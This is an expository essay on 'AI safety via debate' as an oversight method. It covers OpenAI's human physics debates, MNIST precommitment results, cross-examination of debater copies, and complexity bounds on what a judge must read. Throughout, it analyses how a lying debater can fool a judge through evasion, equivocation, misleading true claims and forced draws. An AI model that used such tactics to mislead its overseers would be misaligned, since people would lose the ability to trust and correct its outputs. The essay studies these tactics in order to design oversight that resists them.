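Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, sets out two readings of Fogelin's argument. The first is that framework propositions are by nature beyond rational argument, a claim the philosopher Richard Feldman denied in his reply to Fogelin. The second is that the two sides have too little common ground. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds both ideas in Fogelin's article and points out that a disagreement might be irresolvable in one sense but not in the other. On the second reading, every belief can in principle be justified, but one side offers reasons that the other cannot accept.

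Debate can still produce a verdict in this second kind of deadlock, even when the debaters have nothing in common, because they only have to convince the judge. But the verdict may depend on who the judge is. For example, one judge might think that groups can be owed a remedy, while another thinks that only individuals can. They may both be careful and consistent, but each is a different H with a different set L_H, and Theorem 1 gives no basis for preferring one set over the other.

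### Free-text debates at OpenAI

In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people act as the debaters on tricky physics puzzles with known answers. One person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, before judges who knew less physics. The debaters had no deep disagreement, and both had agreed to take part. At first they could write whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

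The theory relies on the honest debater narrowing the argument to the flaw in the other side's case, but the liar could evade this by pretending not to understand a question or by responding with a new one. Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that more careful reading would not solve this problem. A layperson listening to two physicists, each of whom says the other has made a mistake, can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The liar could also speak first and break the problem down in a misleading way. Each claim might then be true on its own, and the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking the liar's account of the problem.

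Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems that came up and the rule the team added for each. To prevent evasion, the team gave the debate a fixed structure. Both debaters made claims, each could object to the other's, and the next round was about one claim and the objection to it. Whoever won the final round won the debate. The debaters also made their opening claims simultaneously, so that neither could set the terms for the other.

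The new structure also let the liar mislead with true claims. Suppose someone argues for free buses by saying that ridership rose in another city, that passengers there liked the change and that boarding got faster. If all three claims are true, an opponent who must pick one to dispute has no false claim to pick, even if the other city was so different that the comparison is worthless. To address this, the team added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and explain why the claims are misleading when taken together.

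The team also had to decide who picks the next point. When this was decided at random, the liar could return to the same question whenever they got to choose, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could assess. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a liar forcing draws as about a liar winning. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next point. If neither was willing, the debate ended, and if both were, one was picked at random.

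Suppose a win earns 100 points and each choice deducts one. Bob needs at most five choices to find the error in a false count of the primes below 32, so he loses at most five points and more than recovers them by winning. A liar who searches an honest argument never finds a flaw and loses a point with each choice. The deduction also limits how deep a debate can go. For a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the search takes a hundred choices, which would cancel all the points Bob earns by winning. Designers therefore need some idea of how long an honest search will take before they set the deduction.

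The team also added cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a word. They judged their rules mainly by trying to beat them, and didn't measure how often the honest debater won with and without each rule.

### The effect of one rule

Irving and colleagues had made such a measurement in 2018, using a debate without words. Two debaters see an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the judge does not. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or six. The researchers had trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise digits from that many randomly chosen pixels. On random pixels, it is right 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six.

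The rule they tested concerns when the liar has to name a digit. With precommitment, the liar names one before the first pixel is revealed and wins only if the judge prefers that digit to the correct one. Without it, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit, so the liar can change the lie to suit the pixels the honest debater reveals.

| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
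|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the language of quantifiers, the rule moves "there exists a wrong digit" from the end of the formula to the beginning. The liar must then choose the digit before seeing the other moves, just as Alice had to choose z before seeing y when she lost the second game on F. In the pixel debates, this change cuts the liar's wins from about 40% to 15% with four pixels, and from about 26% to 11% with six. It also makes the order of play much less important. With four pixels, the honest debater gains 17 percentage points by moving second if the liar is free to adapt, but only 3 if the liar has committed. A good rule about commitment could therefore give debaters much less reason to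 argue about who speaks first.

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they probably played close to optimally. Committing to a claim may be harder in language than committing to a digit. There are only ten digits, and nobody can reinterpret a 5 as an 8, but a resident who claims that free buses would be "good for the city" can still choose among many meanings of "good" later.

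### What imposed rules leave out

Lawyers constantly argue about procedure, such as whether a question is relevant or a document is admissible. These disputes are part of the contest, but the judge has the authority to end them, so courts still reach verdicts. Designers of AI debate have even more authority, because they can train the debaters under any rules they like. Barnes doubted that political opponents would ever accept a format like hers, but AI debaters don't need to consent. This authority is a good answer to the worry that an argument about the rules could go on forever, but it doesn't show that the rules admit the right evidence.

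Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent has made several others, a rule that would seem odd in a courtroom. Without it, a short debate could not stand in for a large tree of arguments. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude any case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which is how people support much of what they know. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

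That repair needs a new rule for deciding who wins. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual result, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalizes misplaced certainty. If each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result, the liar scores about 0.02 higher than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false. On average, the liar scores about 0.09 lower.

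Experts also know things they can't explain step by step. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, because she has solved hundreds of similar problems. An AI system may likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best very inefficient at drawing out this kind of knowledge, because the judge would have to go back through all the cases behind it. A format that requires a checkable reason for every claim puts the physicist at a disadvantage even when she is right.

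Barnes also suggested banning certain styles of argument, such as harmful kinds of rhetoric or anything that gets political. Such a ban would exclude little that matters in a debate about physics. But whether a city should have free buses is a political question, and a ban broad enough to keep out manipulation might also keep out the residents' reasons.

Even the MNIST game had a rule that excluded useful evidence. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were not completely black, so an honest debater could not show a black spot where an 8 would have a white line. Successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9, and Irving and colleagues think this rule was the likely cause. They could see the pattern because they had the correct label for every image. Nobody has such labels for the questions debate is meant for, so a rule that favoured one kind of wrong answer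 could go unnoticed.

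## What happens when a claim can be read in two ways?

In a formula, a variable has the same value wherever it occurs. In F, for example, z occurs in both the second clause, (¬y ∨ z), and the third, (¬x ∨ ¬z ∨ y). Alice therefore loses the game ∃x∃z∀y F, because she must choose one value of z for both clauses before Bob sets y.

Alice should lose this game whatever her opening move. But suppose she may read z as true in the second clause and false in the third. If she sets x true, F holds whatever Bob does, and she wins. The first clause holds because x is true, the second because z is read as true, and the third because z is read as false.

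Her double reading of z has the same effect as moving after Bob. If he sets y true, only the second clause depends on z, and there she reads z as true. If he sets y false, only the third clause depends on z, and there she reads it as false. So z effectively takes the value of y, which is how she wins the easier game ∃x∀y∃z F. A debater who uses an ambiguous word has the same advantage, because she can wait for the objection before deciding what she meant.

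### True in one sense, useful in another

Ambiguous claims became a problem in OpenAI's physics debates once each round had to focus on a single claim. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on the team's work in late 2019, describes the general pattern. Alice wants to establish a false conclusion Y. She argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If Bob disputes X, Alice says she meant the true reading. If he disputes the step from X to Y, she says she meant the reading that implies Y. The next round covers only the point Bob chose, so she never has to defend both at once.

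Philosophers call it equivocation when a speaker shifts between two readings of a claim in an argument. A similar move is the "motte and bailey", in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

In one of the team's examples, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She argues that there are three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". Each part is true only if its range includes 5.

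| Which ranges include 5 | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Do the two ranges cover each number once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, they count 5 twice |
| Only the lower one | True (2, 3, 5) | False (only 7) | Yes |
| Only the upper one | False (only 2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither | False (only 2, 3) | False (only 7) | No, they leave out 5 |

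Every row contains an error, so Alice's argument fails on any fixed reading. But if she can change rows after hearing Bob's objection, she always has an answer. She couldn't do this in the earlier game on the primes below 32, because the referee made her split a range into parts like "16 to 23" and "24 to 31", which make it clear where each number belongs.

The iceberg example came up in a real debate, and its ambiguity is harder to notice. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge.

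Suppose the iceberg consists of 100 litres of ice, weighing about 90 kilograms, around a 20-litre bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg takes up about 90 litres below the waterline both before and after the air escapes. Before, those 90 litres are 70 of ice and 20 of air. Afterwards, when water has filled the bubble, they are all ice. The trick lies in confusing the displacement of the ice, which has gone up by 20 litres, with the displacement of the whole iceberg, which hasn't changed. The tub could overflow only if the total changed.

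If Bob says the displacement doesn't increase, Alice can reply that she meant the ice. If he says the water won't spill, she can go back to talking about the whole iceberg. "Displacement" might also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air partly supports the iceberg.

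Bob can try to explain to the judge that Alice first used the claim to show that the total rises, but is now defending only a rise in the part made of ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, even though most judges can understand volume and displacement. They expected the problem to be much worse with less familiar concepts.

### Why the judge can't punish ambiguity

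The simple rule that a debater loses for saying something ambiguous would also penalize Bob, because he can't avoid ambiguity either. Under the team's rules, a debater had 250 characters, or about forty words, for the claim under dispute and the two to four claims that supported it. That is too little space to define "displacement" and also argue about it.

The rules let debaters label a piece of text and refer back to it by number, and the judge could trust that the label pointed to the right words. The labels saved space but guaranteed only that the words were the same, whereas a variable in a formula also keeps its value.

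Decomposition makes ambiguity worse. Debate is supposed to break a question that is too big for the judge into pieces small enough to judge, but a sentence usually gets much of its meaning from the sentences around it, and the piece that reaches the judge may have lost that context. For example, "There are two primes between 5 and 10" is clearer next to a claim about the primes between 0 and 5, because a reader can then see that the two ranges are meant to fit together.

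Anthropic (2023) avoided this by replacing the tree of subclaims with one continuous transcript, which the debaters and the judge produce together and the judge evaluates as a whole. A judge who sees every use of a word is more likely to notice that its meaning has changed. But the argument can't be much longer than what the judge can read and remember, so this format loses much of the advantage that the comparison with PSPACE seemed to offer.

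Another approach is to make definitions part of the contest. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), each debater writes a separate entry to define each term. Every entry has a strength, and a claim can't be stronger than the definitions of the terms it uses. If an opponent shows that the definition of "free bus" is poor, every claim about free buses weakens, and so does the conclusion. This gives debaters a good reason to define their terms before arguing. This approach would probably have dealt with "between", which needs only one definition, but the iceberg needs several longer ones.

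### When no description is complete

Sometimes a complete definition would be too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and passes through states too long to write out in the debate. In this example, Alice is lying about the final state. In the halving game she would give the exact state at the midpoint, but here she can only describe it, and many exact states fit her description.

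In the first round, Bob can still work out which half to challenge. Exactly one midpoint state follows from the true starting state, and in the simplified example exactly one leads to Alice's false ending. These two states must differ in at least one bit, so Bob asks Alice for the value of that bit. If her answer matches the state that follows from the start, he challenges the second half, because no state with that bit value leads to her ending. If it matches the other state, he challenges the first half.

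This stops working after two rounds, because the debate is now about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all descriptions. Exponentially many exact midpoints may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many others may fit some reading of the end, while none fits both. Alice's argument is then wrong on every reading, but Bob can't work out which half to attack from one answer about one bit, because it rules out too few readings. He would need more questions than the debate allows.

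The halving trick works for PSPACE because programs in that class have states short enough to write down. Barnes and colleagues expect unresolvable ambiguity to be one symptom of debating questions beyond PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

Ordinary requests for clarification fail because Alice knows why Bob is asking. Once he has attacked one half of her argument, she can choose the meaning that protects it. Cross-examination puts the question to a copy of Alice that doesn't know about the attack. Under the team's rules it goes like this:

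1. Bob chooses something Alice said earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of Alice, saved just after she made that statement, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy knows nothing about the later debate.
3. Bob may put the question to fresh copies several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show.
4. The judge sees the chosen question and answer as part of Bob's argument. The other questions take none of the judge's time.

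In the iceberg debate, Bob asks copies of Alice whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. If the copies usually say "only the ice", he disputes the step from displacement to overflowing, and quotes their answer if Alice tries to change her meaning. If they usually say "ice and air", he disputes the claim that the displacement increases. If they refuse to choose, he can rephrase the question and then show the judge that Alice is being evasive.

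In the game on F, cross-examination would make Alice say what z is before she learns y, which would restore the quantifier order that her double reading had reversed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, describes the same mechanism: the opponent's memory of the debate is erased, the opponent is asked to commit to whether a proposition is true, and the answer goes back into the main debate.

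In theory, a polynomial-time judge can now settle problems in NEXP, whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long proofs. Fortnow's example of a social network with exponentially many members shows how. Suppose Alice claims that the network contains a group of 2¹⁰⁰ people who are all friends with each other. Nobody can list them all, but the judge has a short program that checks whether two given people are friends.

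Without cross-examination, Bob might ask for the seventh name on the list and then the twelfth. Alice remembers her first answer, so she can name one of that person's friends for the twelfth. The judge runs the program and finds that the two are friends, so the claim stands. Alice needs only enough mutual friends to fill the few places Bob has time to ask about, rather than a group of 2¹⁰⁰.

In cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the seventh name and another for the twelfth, and neither copy knows the other's question. The copies can be sure their answers will be consistent only if they all use the same list. If no such group exists, any shared list must repeat a name or include two people who aren't friends. Bob asks for the two places where this happens, and the judge checks the answers. If the copies make up names instead, he can ask two of them for the seventh name and show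 that their answers differ. But if the group does exist, honest copies can agree on one list and pass the judge's check on any pair of questions.

The copies' answers therefore replace an exponentially long document that nobody has to write or read. The same method also fixes the halving game for long computations. If the copies would all agree on the value of every bit of every state, Bob can play as though Alice had written all the states down. He traces the error to a single step, which involves only a few bits. Either the step breaks the rules of the computation, or Alice has changed one of those bits to hide the error, and Bob can quote a copy from the start of the game that gives the original value. He can do this with high probability as long as the copies give that value more than half the time.

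The copies' ignorance also makes this a game of imperfect information, so the PSPACE limit no longer applies. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats the NEXP result as a lower bound, so the format might settle even harder problems. Like the original theorem, the result depends on optimal play.

### Do the copies know enough, and agree enough?

Bob can find the flaw only if he knows how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their report replied that this doesn't follow, because two identical systems racing to solve different puzzles would each spend their time on their own puzzle and learn nothing about the other's. Another comment suggests running the debaters as two outputs of one model, so that they share its internal calculations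 as well as its learned parameters, with the caveat that this leaves a fair amount of uncertainty.

A lying debater also has conflicting incentives, because she wants her copies to give matching answers but wants those answers to surprise Bob, who is another copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves and can't communicate in secret. Any reasoning a player could use to match her teammate's move is also available to the other team. Barnes and colleagues think cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that in any arrangement some player would gain by changing strategy, so training might cycle between strategies without settling.

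Honest debaters can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose an honest copy misunderstands a question 5% of the time. If a liar may ask ten times and show the judge only one answer, there is about a 40% chance that she will get at least one mistake to quote. The judge would need to know how many times she asked. One commenter worried that two honest copies could easily disagree about very obscure and irrelevant questions, such as elaborate versions of the one about a tree falling in a forest. Restricting questions to "yes" or "no" makes answers easier to compare, but then copies can agree in advance to say "yes" to everything.

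A liar may try to avoid a definite answer by saying that a claim "is framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that she can't then use that claim in her own argument, because Bob would quote her answer. This seems right for claims she needs, but they acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the format.

Human debaters are harder to copy, and the weaknesses of the team's substitutes show why copying matters. In one version, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Bob's teammate then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. A commenter pointed out that even a blind guess is right half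 the time, so any team that expected to lose would benefit from demanding this test. The team had not tried it. Another version lets a debater replay the debate from the disputed statement after getting an unexpected answer, which works only if nobody abuses the right to go back.

The case for cross-examination is therefore strong in theory, but the practical evidence is limited to a few promising examples. Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. Some newer formats leave it out. In prover-estimator debate, which researchers designed with such flaws in mind, one side makes claims and the other assigns probabilities to them, with no counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute lists how to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into this format as an open problem.

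### How well do language models resist equivocation?

Language models can use ambiguity to their advantage, as the title of *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) indicates. The most direct evidence on whether they can resist it comes from *Truth or Sophistry?* by Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They built about 19,500 misleading arguments about 1,952 factual questions, using ten fallacies, including equivocation, with one fallacy per argument. A model first had to answer a question correctly and then not accept a false claim that came with no argument. It then faced up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim. The score is the share of cases in which the model had still not switched to a wrong answer.

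| Model | Resisted equivocation | Average for all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89.5% |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies much better on average but barely improved on equivocation, which was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models. The other models did far better. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 yielded to appeals to authority more often than to equivocation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions.

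These models are now old, and the arguments also contained invented facts, which might have persuaded a model when the ambiguity alone would not have. There was no opponent to point out a change of meaning, and no separate judge. The scores show that equivocation can lead a model away from an answer it otherwise gets right, but not how often an honest debater could have prevented this.

Human judges are similarly open to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, and manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. One of the four styles used logical fallacies, but the list of seven, which included the straw man and the false dilemma, did not include equivocation. To test cross-examination properly, researchers would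 need a debater to equivocate in front of a judge, once against an opponent who can question copies of that debater and once against one who can't. Neither study did this.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

An ambiguous claim has several readings, each of which may be definite. Cross-examination helps by making the speaker choose one. Some claims have a different problem that choosing a reading won't fix.

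| Problem | Example | What the speaker can say if someone asks what they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The iceberg's displacement increased" | "I meant only the ice" |
| Vagueness | "That is normal wear and tear" | Perhaps a limit they have just made up |
| Failed presupposition | "The King of France is bald" | Exactly what they said before |
| Merely verbal dispute | "Buses paid for by taxes are free" and "No, they aren't" | Something the other side already accepts |

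A vague word has one meaning with an unclear boundary. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives "normal wear and tear" as an example of a term that sounds specific. A landlord and a tenant will disagree widely about how much damage it covers, and both can defend their reading. If Bob cross-examines copies of an honest debater about exactly how many scratches a floor may have, they may well give different numbers because the debater never had one in mind, and this would look like dishonesty.

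A sentence with a failed presupposition has a clear meaning but takes for granted something that isn't so. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, which it doesn't. Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is therefore false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. Barnes and Christiano use this example to show that "Is this claim true?" may not be a clear enough question for a debate.

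In a merely verbal dispute, the parties disagree only because they use a word differently. In his 2011 article "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposes testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. If two residents stop saying "free" and find that they agree on who pays for the buses and how much, their dispute was verbal. If one of them still thinks that taxpayers shouldn't pay, they have found a real disagreement. A debate format could adopt this test by letting either side demand that both stop using a word.

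An ambiguity can also go unnoticed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes people who all say "equality" and assume they agree, although some mean equal treatment under the rules and others mean equal opportunity. Two AI debaters that are copies of one model will probably use such a word in the same way, so neither has any reason to question it. The judge may understand it differently and approve a conclusion that neither debater meant.

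A missing truth value can leave both players unable to force a win. Suppose a claim c replaces z in F, and Alice chooses x before Bob chooses y. Alice should again set x true. F then has the same truth value as c if Bob sets y true, and the opposite value if he sets y false.

If c is true or false, Bob wins by giving y the opposite truth value. But suppose c is "The King of France is bald", and Strawson is right that it is neither true nor false. Then F is also neither, whichever value Bob chooses. Alice can't make F true and Bob can't make it false, so neither has a winning strategy.

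A judge who has to name a winner can do so by assigning the burden of proof. Alice loses if she must show that F is true, and Bob loses if he must show that it is false. One of them then has a winning strategy again, as in any finite game without draws, but the burden of proof determines which one, so the verdict carries no information about c.

Vague claims raise the same difficulty in borderline cases, at least on the view that such cases have no truth value. Some philosophers believe instead that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Each claim about wear and tear would then be true or false, as the theorem requires, but in borderline cases no debater could show the judge which.

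### Asking which answer is better

To deal with such cases, Barnes and Christiano changed the judge's task to deciding which debater gave the better answer to a question. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, Alice might say "yes" and Bob might say "France has no king". The judge can see that Bob's answer is clearly better without needing a theory of truth. On a vague question, a debater can win by saying where the uncertainty lies, for example by saying that most landlords would accept the scratches but a strict one might not.

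This is an improvement, because a comparison between two answers can have a clear result when neither "true" nor "false" fits. It also rewards a debater for rejecting a bad question. But it loses some of what made the formal game work. In the prime-counting game, a false total always leaves Bob a false part to attack. "Better" has no such guarantee, because Alice can give the better answer to every smaller question and still recommend the worse policy. The team's extra question about the whole round lets Bob object to this, but the judge must then weigh the considerations against each other, with no equivalent of checking that two numbers add up.

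The better of two answers may also be bad. The team told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, reasoning that if judges favour honesty under that assumption, both debaters have a reason to be honest. But the team worried that this instruction might not reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, which could make honesty hard to learn in training.

Sometimes two answers are equally good. A commenter gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which people have mostly dealt with by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a paper on questions without a consensus, allows an AI judge to declare a tie. A tie is often the honest verdict, but allowing ties brings back the problem that a losing debater may try to force one. The commenter also noted that a tie doesn't help someone who has to choose between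 two actions.

We can learn little about such questions from the physics experiments, because the team tried to avoid them. It looked for problems with one clearly right answer, but for several promising ones, someone found a reasonable case for a different answer. The team later added a "question-definer", who could explain what a problem meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. The definer could look at other problems from the same book to see what its author usually assumed.

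Most questions have no such book. One commenter on the report suggests defining a question by what the person who asked it would have said it meant at the time. That works if they meant something definite. The commenter is unsure whether the meaning should include things the person didn't know when they asked. A council member who asks whether free buses would be "good for the city" may not have decided whether "the city" includes the suburbs, and the best answer could depend on that.

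## Does a real argument ever reach a claim that is cheap to check?

Once x, y and z have values, anyone can find out whether F is true by reading its three clauses once. Some disputes in natural language can be settled almost as easily. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether Lee, who is both a keynote speaker and a panellist, can attend both sessions. The organiser needs to read only two lines of the timetable to see that the panel starts at 10:15, before the keynote ends at 10:30, so the claim is false.

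The organiser has to know which two lines to compare, and an opponent can help her find them. Suppose a schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one. If she checks requirements at random, she must check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If Bob knows which one it is and tells her, she only has to check that one.

The organiser could also compare the right two lines but misread 10:15 as 11:15. That would be the judge's mistake, and how much harm such mistakes do is a separate question from whether an easy check exists. More care or more judges might reduce misreading, but they can't help if the argument never reaches something as easy to check as a timetable.

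### One wrong gate in a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much a judge has to read when an opponent can point to the error. The count includes every bit she reads from the question or the transcript. The paper treats a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two values by "and" or "or". Evaluating F takes six gates.

Suppose x and z are true and y is false. Then F is false, but Alice says it is true. The rules require her to write down a value for every gate.

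| Gate | What it computes | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y | true | true |
| 2 | ¬y ∨ z | true | true |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ ¬z | false | true |
| 4 | gate 3 ∨ y | false | true |
| 5 | gate 1 ∧ gate 2 | true | true |
| 6 | gate 4 ∧ gate 5 | false | true |

Alice has three values wrong, but only gate 3 conflicts with its own inputs. Bob names gate 3, and the judge reads Alice's value for it along with x and z and sees that the gate should be false. Alice could have written "false" for gate 3, but then gate 4 would not follow from its inputs. If she corrected gate 4 as well, gate 6 would not follow, and if she corrected gate 6, she would be admitting that F is false. If all her values were correct, no gate would conflict with its inputs and Bob would have no error to name.

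Bob needs log₂ s bits, rounded up, to name one of s gates. The judge reads those bits and three more, for the gate's value and its two inputs, which gives the paper's bound of log(size) + 3. For F, she reads six bits, which saves nothing because she could have read x, y and z herself. She reads 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 33 for one with a billion.

In the prime-counting game, the players instead work down from the conclusion to a single fact, and the judge follows every move. The same method works on circuits, but the judge reads about one bit per layer of gates. On a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers, she would read 1,001 bits instead of 23. The 23-bit method shifts work from the judge to the debaters, because Alice has to write out a million values and Bob has to search them.

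The general result, that about log n bits are enough for any problem debate can decide efficiently, comes from applying this method to the judge's own work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take to pick the winner, Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. (The paper calls this cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater.)

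The paper estimates that a judge would read around 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, but that is closer to a minimum. If she reads k bits, choosing each place to look based on what she has already read, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places she could look, and these must include every bit of the question that could affect the answer. If judging takes n³ steps, the bound comes to about 63 bits. Even at a minute per bit, she would finish in about an hour, so reading time is not the obstacle as long as a wrong argument must contain a wrong step that can be checked on its own.

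### When nobody can write out the steps

This method needs a circuit that both debaters and the judge know, because otherwise the judge can't tell which values a gate should combine. For counting primes, a short program supplies the circuit. But a person who decides that a contract clause is unfair can't list the steps she took to decide, so Alice can't write them out for Bob to point to the wrong one. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open what happens to the bound when the judge's steps can't be listed, or when the debate has to consult human values.

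Single-prover protocols have a similar requirement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, the judge has a description of the computation she wants done and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. The paper leaves for future work the case where she has no description, which includes training an AI on a task that people don't know how to do. A city council deciding whether free buses are wise also has no such description.

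Brown-Cohen and colleagues' oracle model avoids part of this problem by treating a human verdict as a single step, so the last check is to ask someone. The instructions that combine the verdicts still have to be explicit. Having an opponent who can point to the disputed verdict also matters a great deal, because one wrong verdict among billions might reverse the result. Without that opponent, the judge would be like the organiser checking requirements at random. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites proofs that efficient verification by a single prover is impossible for arbitrary computations of this kind.

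A real argument can reach a claim that is easy to check if it concerns a "robust" computation, one whose result survives a small share ε of wrong verdicts. A lie about the result then requires many wrong verdicts, so random checks can catch it. According to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), the number of human judgments in the protocol from *How to Avoid Debate* grows in proportion to 1/ε. If at least 1% of the verdicts behind a lie must be wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

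### Support that never runs out

F has three variables, so the game on it ends after three moves. In the prime-counting game, every round halves the range until one number is left. In an ordinary argument, nothing has to shrink with each step. If a resident says that free buses raised ridership in another city, someone can ask why the same would happen here. The resident might answer that the two cities are equally dense, but then she has to explain why density matters. Each answer is another claim that can be questioned in the same way. Ancient sceptics argued that a chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back on itself or stop at something nobody has defended.

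Under Irving and colleagues' stopping rule for debate in English, the debate ends when one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge can't end it just because she feels ready to decide. In the vacation example, she might have felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport. The rule is sensible, but it replaces a check of the claim with a debater's prediction about the judge.

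Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement, because a debate isn't working if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. This would detect a debate that never settles, but not one that settles on a false answer.

A real argument does sometimes reach a claim that is easy to check. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. They may say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, and each may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave some green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn. Eventually they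 disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

In informal play, the honest side usually won. A debater may not need to reveal the pixel, since an opponent who could disprove a claim about its colour but lets it stand has in effect conceded it. But the threat of revealing the pixel works only because the debater could do it. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

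### Cutting a claim out of its context

Even a simple factual claim may be hard to check out of context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of the claim that John Smith supports government regulation, taken from a discussion of a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. The missing context would become apparent only after the check had gone wrong.

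The paper proposes testing claims by adding the context back and seeing whether the verdict changes. This is a good way to evaluate a system that splits text into claims, but it is less useful to a judge in a debate, who would have to read the context that decomposition was supposed to save her from reading. Another claim-splitting method, in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), allows the output "Cannot be decontextualized" for sentences that don't make sense on their own, a label that no clause of F would need.

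### Judging a film review one step at a time

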